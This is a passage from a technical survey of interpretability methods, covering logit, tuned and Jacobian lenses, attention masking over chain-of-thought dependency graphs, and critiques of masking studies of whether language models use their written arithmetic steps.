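The model may also hold the number in a form closer to a word. According to *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), when Llama-3 predicts a number, its middle-layer states pass near the unembedding rows of English number words. The lens might then rank "eight" above "8", and a researcher who counted only numerals would miss the number. This is why *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looked for "11", "eleven" and "eleventh" among the top ten tokens.

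Something similar happens when a model converts a word from one writing system to another. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-2-13B to convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In layers 20 to 40, the lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters, "ka", "adu" and "va", before the Devanagari characters appeared. They used this older model for the illustration because newer tokenisers split Devanagari characters into bytes, which breaks the lens output into fragments.

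### Matches by chance

Accepting several spellings and searching the top ten tokens makes a result easier to detect, but it also makes false positives more likely. When a prompt is full of numbers, many of the top tokens are likely to be numbers too, and one may match the result by chance. Such matches would be extremely rare if the ten tokens were drawn at random from the entire vocabulary.

Suppose the top ten tokens at some layer are ten different numbers picked at random from 1 to 99. They will include the right answer about 10% of the time. If the researcher counts a match in any of 32 layers, and each layer's ten are picked independently, the rate rises to about 97%. Neighbouring layers have similar rankings, so the real rate of chance matches would be between these two figures. Chance matches are a bigger problem with single-digit results, because the top ten can contain all ten digits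 and match every time.

One way to check for chance matches is to run the same search for a wrong number, such as the intermediate result from a different prompt. If the right number turns up in 60% of cases and the wrong one in 50%, most of the matches are probably due to chance.

Another way to reduce false matches is to require a minimum probability. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1. Gurgurov and colleagues count a token only if it ranks first and has a probability above 0.1. These rules miss fainter signals. In the table of invented logits, a top-rank rule would miss the 6 at layer 20, even though 6 already has a higher logit than any other digit.

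### Skewed scores in early layers

A probability threshold also assumes that the lens's probabilities mean something, and in early layers they often don't. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large amount of text, once with the lens at layer $l$ and once with the model's own output. If the lens were unbiased, the averages would match. They measured the difference as

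$$\sum_v \bar{p}(v)\,\log_2\frac{\bar{p}(v)}{\bar{q}_l(v)}$$

where $\bar{p}(v)$ is the model's average probability for token $v$ and $\bar{q}_l(v)$ is the lens's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the result was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token that the model uses a sixteenth of the probability it should have. By comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

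The logit lens can give false positives in arithmetic. If it favours the token "1" at layer 5 whatever the prompt, the answer will seem to appear that early in every sum whose result starts with 1. Researchers can detect this bias by comparing prompts with different answers and checking whether "1" scores higher when it is correct.

The lens hardly works in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read. At the position of 47 in a sum, such a lens would return 47 and give no information about the calculation. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Including the model's last layer in the lens helped only partly.

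Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to gradual changes in how the hidden states are arranged. The further apart two layers are, the less their states vary along the same directions. A few entries in a hidden state can also become so large that they dominate the rest, as two do in layer 4 of Pythia 12B. The unembedding is fitted to the last layer's states, so it can decode those of earlier layers incorrectly.

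### Correct answers that fade before the output

The lens can also show the correct answer in middle layers, only for the signal to weaken before the output, as happened in five of the models in *Senses Wide Shut*. Datta and colleagues looked for the components that cause such losses in a counting task.

Models of 2 to 9 billion parameters were given prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Most models did little better than that, and several almost always answered 1. Yet in most layers, linear probes could read the count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy, on words that were not in the probes' training data. Probe accuracy was below 80% at the end of the prompt, where Qwen2.5-3B predicts the answer.

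Datta and colleagues then applied the lens to about 100 wrong answers and tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer increased the gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, the attention heads added another 9 points and the MLP added 8. In LLaMA3.2-3B, nearly all of the late increase, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

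The gap is a poor measure of suppression, though. The study used prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive at the last layer. The gap also grows when the model becomes more confident. If a middle layer gives the tokens "1" and "3" a probability of 0.02 each, and the last layer gives them 0.5 and 0.3, the gap has grown from 0 to 0.2, even though the probability of the correct answer, 3, has risen fifteenfold. A falling logit margin for the correct answer would be better evidence, since the margin doesn't grow just because other tokens lose probability.

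Activation patching provides some independent support for the idea of a suppressing component. Datta and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from a run on one prompt into a run on another with a different count. Copying most heads had little effect or made the first prompt's answer more likely. Copying one late head in Qwen2.5-3B instead lowered that answer's margin by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs, which is a small effect for a model that nearly always answers 1.

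### A visible token need not be used

The model with two-entry states also shows that the lens can rank a token first even when that token plays no part in the answer. When the answer is 7, the state is (0.1, −2), and the lens ranks "4" first because of the 0.1. The next layer adds the second entry to the first, and the model answers 7. Changing the 0.1 to 0 removes the lead of "4", but the next layer then produces (−2, −2) and the answer is still 7. Changing the −2 to 2 instead leaves the lens reading before that layer unchanged, but the answer becomes 4.

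Lincroft and colleagues give an example of a milder mismatch in a real model. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at the word "Tower". When they copied this state into a prompt that asks which city the Colosseum is in, the answer changed from Rome to Paris, even though "France" ranked higher.

Patching the whole state shows that something in it matters, but a state contains much more than its top token. To test a visible number, a researcher can change only the part that the lens reads. Suppose a model calculates (3 + 5) × 2 and the lens shows an 8 in a middle layer. She can push the state from "8" towards "9" with

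$$h' = h + \alpha\,(u_9 - u_8)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If later layers use the visible 8, the answer should change from 16 to 18. If they don't, the push may make the token "9" itself more likely at the output, but it should not make 18 more likely. An answer of 18 would show that the number is causally used.

Without such an intervention, the lens shows only correlations, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) emphasises in its survey of interpretability methods. Yan gives the same caveat about the stages found in LLaMA-3.

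### Training the lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct the distortions of early layers with a version they call the tuned lens. It adjusts the hidden state before applying the ordinary lens:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_l(h) = \mathrm{lens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ converts directions used in layer $l$ into those used in the last layer. The vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average, which the ordinary lens treats as zero. Each layer has its own matrix and vector. Belrose and colleagues started both with no adjustment, then trained them on about 66 million tokens of ordinary text to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, while keeping the model fixed.

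In the two-entry model, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

adds the second entry to the first, just as the next layer does. It turns (0.1, 2) into (2.1, 2) and (0.1, −2) into (−1.9, −2), so the tuned lens ranks the right token first both times. Training would find a matrix of this kind because it makes the lens agree with the model's answers.

Belrose and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters and found that the tuned lens was far less biased than the logit lens and better at predicting the next token. The later paper *What do your logits know?* (2026) also describes the tuned lens's predictions for intermediate layers as better calibrated. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B did about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

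A tuned lens is a trained probe, so it can show an answer the model has not yet computed. Suppose every training prompt multiplies a sum by 4, as in (2 + 3) × 4 or (1 + 6) × 4. At a middle layer, the model has computed only the sum, 5 or 7. The tuned lens can learn to turn 5 into 20 and 7 into 28, because it is trained to predict the model's final output. It would then show 20 at a layer where the model has only computed 5, while the ordinary logit lens, if it worked at that layer, would show 5.

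Training on general text makes such a specific shortcut less likely, but it still seems to happen in practice. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports a criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with unwritten intermediate steps. This is a serious drawback for research on arithmetic, because researchers are often looking for the intermediate results. The tuned lens is also very flexible. For states with 2,560 entries, its matrix for a single layer has about 6.6 million adjustable weights, compared with about 25,600 for a linear probe that identifies one of ten digits.

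Training the tuned lens on the model's own output avoids rewarding it for picking up information that doesn't help predict that output. When the model writes a wrong digit, a probe trained on correct answers may still find the right one, but a well-trained tuned lens would tend to predict the wrong one. For the same reason, the tuned lens can't replace a probe for a carry, since a carry is rarely the next token.

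Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on the same directions as the tuned lens. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed them from the model's hidden states. The directions that most affected the lens's output tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. The researchers ran this test on ordinary text, so it doesn't establish that the model uses any particular number the tuned lens shows when the model does a sum.

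The Jacobian lens, a more recent alternative, measures how later layers respond to the hidden state instead of being trained to match the model's output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes it as reading a hidden state by its average effect on present and future outputs. For each layer, researchers calculate how much a small change in each entry of the hidden state changes each entry of the final state. They average these results over many texts and positions to get a matrix $J_l$, then apply the logit lens to $J_l h$. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the same as applying the logit lens to $h$.

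In the two-entry model, $J$ is the same matrix as $A$ above, so the Jacobian lens also ranks the right token first. But averaging over prompts can hide information. If the later layers added the second entry to the first in half of all prompts and subtracted it in the other half, the effects would cancel. The Jacobian lens would then give the same useless reading as the logit lens, even though every answer depends on the second entry.

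Dalton used a Jacobian lens on Olmo-3-7B. The lens had been fitted to the base model on 616 short texts, and he applied it to the later versions without refitting. He treats its output as a description of the words a state disposes the model to produce, and cautions that it is neither the model's next-token prediction nor evidence that the model uses the information.

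## How is attention masked along the graph of a chain of thought?

Probes and the logit lens read one hidden state at a time. Attention masking tests a connection between two parts of the text. Suppose the question is "B is the sum of 2 and 3, and A is 1 more than B. What is A?", and the model writes this chain of thought:

- B = 2 + 3
- B = 5
- A = 1 + B
- A = 1 + 5
- A = 6

To write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", the model needs the value of B. It could read the value from "B = 5" or add 2 and 3 again. A researcher can block attention from "A = 1 + 5" to "B = 5" and check whether the 5 becomes harder to predict.

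A researcher needs a chain-of-thought graph to choose which attention connections to block. Its nodes are spans, runs of consecutive tokens that express one step or value. An edge leads from one span to a later one if the value in the first is needed to compute the second. Edges only point forwards, so the graph has no loops.

### A graph from a known program

Lumbantobing and Situngkir knew the graph in advance because a program had produced the worked sums on which they trained their model. Each step of such a program computes a variable from other variables:

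$$X_v = f_v(\ldots, X_u, \ldots)$$

The program's graph has an edge from $u$ to $v$ if $X_u$ is a direct input to $X_v$. The researcher then assigns each step to the span of text that expresses it. Some steps may have no span, because a program can compute values that the text leaves out.

For the five lines above, this gives four edges. "B = 2 + 3" leads to "B = 5". Both "B = 5" and "A = 1 + B" lead to "A = 1 + 5", which leads to "A = 6". There is no edge from "B = 5" to "A = 6", although A depends on B, because the last step uses only 1 and 5, which are both in "A = 1 + 5".

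This method needs chains that follow the program closely enough for a script to find the spans. That is realistic for a small model trained only on chains in one format. A general-purpose model can solve the same problem in many ways, so a single program rarely fits all its chains.

### A graph from matching expressions

In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) built graphs for 1,671 mathematics problems without such a program. They had OpenAI's o3 model write the solutions and kept only those with correct answers. They then extracted the numbers and formulas from the question, the chain and the answer, and parsed each into a tree. The tree for 1 + B, for example, has a node for the sum and branches for 1 and B. Two expressions match if they are written identically or their trees share a node, so 4 matches 4 + 5.

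The algorithm works backwards from the answer:

1. Compare the answer with every earlier expression, starting with the nearest, and draw an edge to each match.
2. Repeat the search from each match, looking only at expressions that come before it.
3. Stop when only expressions from the question are left to search.
4. Remove every expression that has no path to the question.
5. Reverse all the edges so that they lead from the question to the answer.

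With each line of the example as one expression, the matching rule finds all four edges of the program's graph and adds three that are not in it.

| Line | Earlier lines it needs | Earlier lines it matches |
|---|---|---|
| B = 5 | B = 2 + 3 | B = 2 + 3 |
| A = 1 + B | none | B = 2 + 3, B = 5 |
| A = 1 + 5 | B = 5, A = 1 + B | B = 5, A = 1 + B |
| A = 6 | A = 1 + 5 | A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5 |

"A = 1 + B" matches "B = 5" because both contain B, but the model can write "A = 1 + B" from the question without knowing that B is 5. The KisMATH graphs probably contain many edges between expressions like these. The graphs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average about 14 nodes and 41 edges, and 14 nodes allow at most 91 edges. The graphs for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, average about 51 nodes and 567 edges.

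Numbers can also match by coincidence. If an unrelated earlier line contained a 5, the algorithm would connect it to "A = 1 + 5". The algorithm can also drop a number the solution needs. If a chain notes separately that an hour has 60 minutes and the question doesn't mention 60, step 4 removes the 60.

In about 10% of cases the search found no path between the question and the answer, and Saha and colleagues repaired the graph by hand. In most of these cases, they fixed broken formulas or rewrote phrases such as "4+5 is 9" as equations. The method doesn't suit geometry or abstract mathematics, where a sentence like "Let O be the midpoint of AB" relates two things without an equation.

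The experiments used the five longest paths from the question to the answer for each GSM8K problem, and the ten longest for each problem in the harder sets. In the example, the longest path runs through all five lines in order and includes the unnecessary edge from "B = 5" to "A = 1 + B". Choosing long paths therefore favours paths with extra edges over the shortest chain of dependence.

They then gave o3's solutions to fifteen other models and masked attention as those models read them. The results therefore describe how a model reads a finished solution, and a model may treat steps it wrote itself differently. Lumbantobing and Situngkir masked attention in chains that the tested model had written itself.

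Long chains also contain plans, doubts and corrections, which have no expressions to match. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used whole sentences as spans and had GPT-4o list the earlier sentences that each one directly uses. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) provides about 1,300 chains with the relations between steps labelled, partly by hand. These graphs only describe how the steps of the written solution depend on one another, and the model may compute its next token in another way.

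### Setting attention scores to minus infinity

Once the researcher has chosen an edge from span $u$ to span $v$, she changes the attention scores before the softmax:

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \text{ is in } v \text{ and } j \text{ is in } u \\[4pt] \dfrac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and the key, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in the key. The model already masks later positions in the same way. The model's weights and the text stay the same.

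After the softmax, a masked token has no weight, and the others share what it had. Suppose an attention head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the researcher masks the first. The remaining weights add up to 0.5, so the softmax divides each by 0.5:

$$(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2) \;\longrightarrow\; (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.4)$$

Setting the first weight to zero after the softmax instead would give weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.2, which would also weaken the signal the head passes on. Masking before the softmax avoids this, but it doubles the influence of the other two tokens, so the output can change even if the masked token contained nothing useful. The marker at the start of the text is an extreme case, so Mamidanna and colleagues left it visible.

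The mask has to cover every head in every layer to block the direct connection between the two spans. If it covered only layer 10, the later span could still attend to the earlier one in layer 11. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, information can pass between token positions only through attention heads, so masking all of them is enough.

Some researchers mask fewer layers to find out where a transfer happens. *Back to the Question* (2026) masks attention within a band of layers, such as layers 9 to 17, in models that process images and text. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) moves a window of masked layers through models that process sound. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) blocks attention in the last two layers of a small model trained on a symbolic reasoning task. It masks both layers together because information could bypass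 a mask in just one.

A model predicts each token from the hidden state one position earlier, so the mask in the formula doesn't affect the prediction of the target span's first token. When the span is "A = 1 + 5", the mask does affect the prediction of the 5, because the model makes that prediction at the plus sign, which is inside the span. But if the span were only the "5", the plus sign would be outside it, and the researcher would have to extend the mask one position to the left.

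### Blocking one edge or a whole span

The formula above describes edge masking, which blocks attention from one later span to one earlier span. If the researcher masks the edge from "B = 5" to "A = 1 + 5", the lines "A = 1 + B" and "A = 6" can still attend to "B = 5".

Attention suppression stops all later tokens from attending to a chosen span. For example, suppressing "B = 5" stops the three lines after it from attending to it. Bogdan and colleagues suppressed one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. Saha and colleagues suppressed larger sets of spans, such as all the expressions on a path or all the expressions in the chain that belong to the graph. They also left these expressions visible and suppressed the rest of the chain.

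Bogdan and colleagues say their suppression method aims to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. They contrast it with resampling, in which the model replaces a sentence with a different one and rewrites the rest of the chain. Suppression keeps the later text fixed, but it also changes the hidden states of the sentences in between, since they can't attend to the suppressed sentence either. If a later sentence relies on those states, the resulting effect on it is indirect. Edge masking is a narrower test because it leaves the states of the lines in between unchanged.

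### Measuring the damage

In these experiments, the researcher usually feeds the finished chain to the model and compares its predictions with and without the mask. The simplest measure is the rise in negative log-likelihood, summed over the tokens of the target span:

$$\Delta_{u \to v} = \sum_{i \in v} \big( \ln p(c_i) - \ln p_{\text{masked}}(c_i) \big)$$

Here $p(c_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the written token $c_i$. If the mask lowers the probability of the 5 from 0.9 to 0.3, this token contributes ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms. A negative value means the mask made the written token more likely.

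The formula sums the mask's effect over all the tokens in a span, so a long span can have a large total even if the effect on each token is small. It also treats all tokens alike. Masking "B = 5" may make the model less certain about the format of the next equation as well as about the 5. Looking at the digit alone helps to separate these two effects. If the probability lost by the digit moves to other digits, the mask has probably removed the model's access to the value, whereas a shift towards words or punctuation suggests that it has disrupted the model's prediction of the format.

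The formula uses the tokens in the chain, whether or not they are correct. If the model had written "B = 6" and then "A = 1 + 6", the researcher would measure the effect on the second 6. This lets her test whether a model follows a connection even when it gets the arithmetic wrong.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with which Belrose and colleagues measured the logit lens's bias, compares the model's predictions for every token $w$ in the vocabulary:

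$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{p_{\text{masked}}(w)}$$

Suppose the probabilities of 5, 6 and 7 change from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the token written in the chain is 5, its negative log-likelihood stays the same, but the divergence between the two distributions is 0.42 nats. The divergence is never negative, so it measures the size of the change but not whether the written token became more or less likely.

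Bogdan and colleagues take the logarithm of each token's divergence and average these over the sentence. This keeps one strongly affected token from dominating the average, which can be a disadvantage in arithmetic. For example, a three-token span with divergences of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 has an average logarithm of −3.07, while a span with a divergence of 0.05 at every token has an average of −3.00. The second span scores higher, even though the first might contain the only digit that the mask made unpredictable.

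A third option is to look at the final answer. Saha and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's prediction for the answer's first token. Entropy is higher when the model is less certain, but it can stay the same when the prediction changes, for example from 99% confidence in 6 to 99% confidence in 3. They therefore also counted how often the top prediction changed. Both measures cover only the first token, so in a model with one token per digit they would miss a change from 65 to 61.

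The final answer is also a poor test of whether an early edge matters. If a researcher masks the edge from "B = 5" to "A = 1 + 5" but keeps the text fixed, the model can still attend to the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" when it gets to "A = 6". It can therefore give the right answer even if the mask made that 5 almost impossible to predict.

All of these measures work better on problems that the model reliably solves without a mask. *Direct or Mediated?* uses only such problems because the effect of a mask is hard to interpret when the prediction was already wrong.

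### The information contrast

Masking any span can disturb the model. Lumbantobing and Situngkir therefore subtract the effect of masking a control span $u'$, which comes before the target but has no edge to it in the graph:

$$\Gamma = \Delta_{u \to v} - \Delta_{u' \to v}$$

They call this the information contrast. Suppose the chain also contains the line "C = 7", which isn't needed to find A. Masking "B = 5" lowers the probability of the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" from 0.9 to 0.3, while masking "C = 7" lowers it only to 0.81.

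| Masked span | Probability of the 5 | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| B = 5 (required) | 0.30 | ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10 |
| C = 7 (control) | 0.81 | ln(0.90/0.81) = 0.11 |

The contrast is 1.10 − 0.11 = 0.99 nats, which equals ln(0.81/0.30) because the starting probability cancels out. The 5 is therefore 2.7 times as likely when the control span is masked as when the required span is masked.

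The result depends on the choice of control. In the original five lines, "B = 2 + 3" is the only line that comes before "A = 1 + 5" and has no edge to it. But a model can work out from it that B is 5, so masking it may do damage and make the contrast too small. A better control is a span from which the model can't work out B, such as "C = 7".

The control should also be about as far from the target as the required span is. If required spans are usually close to the target and control spans are drawn from anywhere earlier in the chain, a positive contrast may only mean that nearby text matters more. *ReasoningFlow*, for example, tested the suppression scores from *Thought Anchors* against labelled relations between steps, in chains that QwQ-32B wrote for AIME problems. The scores predicted the relations better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps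 did. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* requires the control to precede the target but sets no condition on its distance or length.

Length matters because masking more tokens usually redistributes more attention. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with a random span of the same size. "C = 7" also controls for length because it has as many tokens as "B = 5", and it has the same format.

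A matched control also helps account for any disturbance that masking itself may cause, since models are not trained with parts of their attention missing. Bogdan and colleagues therefore list it as an assumption that suppression does not cause problematic behaviour, and their discussion names the unusual input as a limitation. Saha and colleagues cite the assumption as if it were established. Subtracting the control's effect removes the general disturbance only if both masks disturb the model equally.

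### Routes around the mask

Even with a well-matched control, the contrast doesn't measure everything the model gets from a span. The 5 in "B = 5" can influence later predictions through several routes, some of which neither kind of mask blocks.

| Route to a later prediction | Edge masking | Attention suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attention to "B = 5" | Closed | Closed |
| Hidden states of later lines that attended to "B = 5" | Open | Closed |
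| A later line that repeats the 5 | Open | Open |
| Adding 2 and 3 again | Open | Open |

The hidden states are the least obvious route. When the model processes "A = 1 + B", attention may copy the value 5 from "B = 5" into the hidden state at the letter B. When the model then writes "A = 1 + 5", it can get the 5 from that state without attending to "B = 5".

Abhinandan and colleagues describe this kind of leak in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They blocked the prompt's last token, where the model begins its answer, from attending to the question. The tokens in between could still attend to the question and carry its information to the last token. With the question after the image, accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items fell from 58.8% to 53.2%, while masking a random span of the same size lowered it by only 0.8 points. They attribute the limited drop to the intermediate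 tokens. But the unmasked model was only about nine points better than guessing, so a drop of 5.6 points is a large share of that margin.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, deal with the same issue in written reasoning. They stop the answer tokens from attending to the question, so that the model has to rely on its chain of thought. The model could read the question while it wrote the chain, so the chain's hidden states may still contain information from the question. Deleting the question before the model answers would remove this information too, because the model would have to recompute those states without the question. Wang and colleagues report better accuracy with masking than with deletion. This fits the idea that the chain's states carry useful information from the question, but deletion might also lower accuracy because a chain without a question is an unusual input.

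One way to find a hidden route is to mask several edges, separately and together. *Direct or Mediated?* separates three connections, from the sound to the written prompt, from the sound to the answer and from the prompt to the answer. In the arithmetic example, a researcher could mask the edge from "B = 5" to "A = 1 + 5", then the one from "A = 1 + B" to "A = 1 + 5", and then both. With invented probabilities, the results might look like this:

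| Masked for "A = 1 + 5" | Probability of the 5 | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | – |
| B = 5 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| A = 1 + B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.20 | 1.50 |

Masking each line separately would suggest that neither matters much, because the model can switch to the other. Masking both shows that the model needs at least one of them, but it doesn't prove that the value passed through the letter B, because "A = 1 + B" also specifies which sum to write. To check this, the researcher could mask the edges from "B = 5" to both "A = 1 + B" and "A = 1 + 5". The model could then still read the sum, but the value could no longer pass directly from "B = 5" to the letter B.

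Repeated values cause a different problem. If the chain contains "B = 5" and then "A = 1 + 5", suppressing "B = 5" leaves the second 5 in place, so the model may still predict "A = 6" easily. Without the first 5, the model might have written something other than "A = 1 + 5", but this effect isn't measured when the text is fixed. To include such effects, the researcher can let the model write the rest of the chain with the mask in place. The new chain may then differ from the original, which makes it harder to compare single steps.

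The model may also recompute B by adding 2 and 3. Masking "B = 2 + 3" together with "B = 5" makes this harder, but both numbers also appear in the question. Masking more of these sources moves the input further from the training data, which makes it harder to tell whether an error comes from the missing value or from the unusual input.

When the control is well matched, a large information contrast is therefore good evidence that the model used the direct connection between two spans. A contrast near zero is much weaker evidence that the model did not use the value, because the value may have reached the later span by another route.

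## Do masking experiments show that models use their written steps?

Saha and colleagues masked the mathematical expressions in short solutions to 1,671 problems and measured the effect on the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues masked one sentence at a time in 20 much longer chains and measured the effect on later sentences. Both groups found that masking changes the model's predictions, but it is harder to tell how much of the change comes from losing the content of a step.

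### Masking the mathematics in o3's solutions

Of the 1,671 problems, 983 come from GSM8K, 384 from MATH500 (a set of competition problems) and 304 from AIME. The fifteen models have 1 to 70 billion parameters and belong to the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek R1 families. Each model received five worked examples, a problem and o3's solution, then predicted the first token of the answer. One mask hid every expression in the solution that belonged to the graph, and the other hid the rest, which was mostly words.

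The table gives averages over the fifteen models, except for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, where it gives the range. This distance compares the distributions of the answer prediction's entropy with and without the mask. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, nothing masked | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Entropy, mathematics masked | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
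| KS distance, mathematics masked | 0.97–1.00 | 0.42–0.74 | 0.31–0.98 |
| Answer changed, mathematics masked | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.1% |
| Answer changed, the rest masked | 10.3% | 29.3% | 30.1% |

On GSM8K, the models relied heavily on the expressions and little on the words. On the two harder sets, the difference between the masks' effects was much smaller, and for most models it was not statistically significant.

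The averages hide large differences between models, as these six examples show.

| Model | Entropy on GSM8K, mathematics masked | GSM8K answers changed: mathematics / rest masked | AIME answers changed: mathematics / rest masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.88 | 85.5% / 69.8% | 78% / 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.27 | 49.6% / 10.6% | 22% / 38% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.02 | 39.0% / 0.7% | 13% / 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 62.3% / 1.6% | 21% / 27% |
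| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 3.58 | 96.2% / 22.6% | 38% / 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 3.92 | 84.5% / 0.9% | 30% / 12% |

Gemma 3 27B's average entropy rose to only 0.27, but its answer changed on half of the GSM8K problems, so it must often have assigned high probability to a different answer.

DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter model by training Llama 3.3 70B on chains written by the much larger R1. Masking the mathematics changed this model's answers more often than those of the original Llama. The training may have made the model rely more on written numbers, and may also have made it less robust when reading a short solution in another model's style.

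Masking the mathematical expressions changed the answers to AIME problems less than half as often as the answers to GSM8K problems, even though the AIME graphs contain an average of 38.5 expressions per solution and the GSM8K graphs only 9.3. Saha and colleagues suggest that in harder problems, the words between the expressions carry part of the deduction. This would explain why masking the words had a larger effect on AIME, but not why two thirds of the AIME answers stayed the same when the mathematics was masked. The models may have seen these public problems in training and remembered some answers. The parser may also have missed expressions that revealed the answer, and with single-digit tokens a model can get the first digit right by luck.

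### The answer on the last line

The solutions in this experiment usually end with the answer. One finishes by adding 18 and 32 dumplings to get 50, which is the answer the model then has to give. Masking all the mathematics hides this final 50 along with the earlier mathematics. A model that only copied the last number in the solution would therefore also fail when the mathematics was masked and succeed when only the words were masked.

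The researchers also suppressed the expressions on one path through the graph at a time. This raised the entropy as well, but each path ends in an expression that matches the answer, and the longest paths probably run through the last line in most cases. Masking everything except the final result could have separated copying from the use of earlier steps, but they report no such test.

Even that test would reveal little about the earlier steps, because a model that can attend to the 50 doesn't need to attend to 18 and 32 again. A better test would be to mask the intermediate result, the line that gives 18 as the number eaten by the women, and see whether the 18 in "18 + 32" becomes harder to predict.

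Saha and colleagues conclude that the expressions mediate between the question and the answer, and they call this a necessary condition for reasoning. For a chain to mediate, the question has to affect the chain and the chain has to affect the answer. Masking tests only the chain's effect on the answer, because o3's text stays the same. Testing the question's effect on the chain would require changing a number in the question and letting the model write a new chain. The condition is also easy to meet, since a model can do so just by copying the last number in the chain.

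The use of solutions written by o3 further limits the conclusion. o3 reasons privately before it writes a solution, so the text may not contain the steps it used. All the solutions were also correct, so a model would give the same token whether it followed them or worked out the answer from the question.

Putting a wrong number in the solution would distinguish these models. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a test that adds small random offsets to the numbers in a step and checks whether the answer changes. It runs the test once with the earlier steps intact and once with all of them altered, because an intact earlier step may supply the correct value. An unchanged answer is still ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the step or may have read it and corrected the error. Saha and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models often corrected a planted error from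 the surrounding text.

### Graph paths and random paths

In another experiment, without masking, Saha and colleagues tested whether models have something like the graph inside them. For each path in the graph, they multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in the path's expressions, with each token predicted from all the text before it. They compared this product with the products for random paths, each made of the same number of tokens picked from outside the graph in the same solution. A graph path's score is the share of random paths with a lower product.

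Many graph paths beat every random path. The scores had a peak at 100% for all fifteen models on all three sets, except Llama 3.3 70B on AIME. The researchers take this as a sign that the models internally implement a structure similar to the graph.

A simpler explanation is that numbers in a worked solution are easier to predict than words. After "18 + 32 =", almost any model will give 50 a probability close to 1. The words before the equation could have been "total dumplings cooked", "dumplings made in all" or many other phrases, so each word has a lower probability. Matching the number of tokens does not correct for this.

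The calculation also doesn't use the graph's edges. The model predicts each expression from all the preceding text, whether or not an edge connects it to the previous expression on the path. Any selection of expressions from the graph would therefore get a similar score. A fairer comparison would use random paths made of other mathematical expressions and measure how much each expression depends on its predecessor in the graph, for example with edge masking.

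Some models also gave low scores to a share of the graph paths. On a sample of 100 AIME problems, the average log probability of a path was −0.01 for Qwen 3 32B and −1.76 for DeepSeek R1 32B, or probabilities of about 99% and 17%. Saha and colleagues suggest that the less certain model explores more ways to solve a problem, and that its lead should grow with more attempts. In their figures, however, the lead stayed at three points. DeepSeek solved 71.6% of the problems in one attempt and Qwen 68.6%, and with ten attempts they solved 90% and 87%. DeepSeek's scores may be lower simply because o3 worded the paths differently from how DeepSeek usually would.

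### Twenty chains that the model wrote itself

Bogdan and colleagues masked sentences in chains that the tested model had written itself, which avoided the problem of borrowed text. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's chains. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. The analysis covers only the sentences before the model settled on an answer. They counted the model as settled once more than 98% of new continuations reached the same answer.

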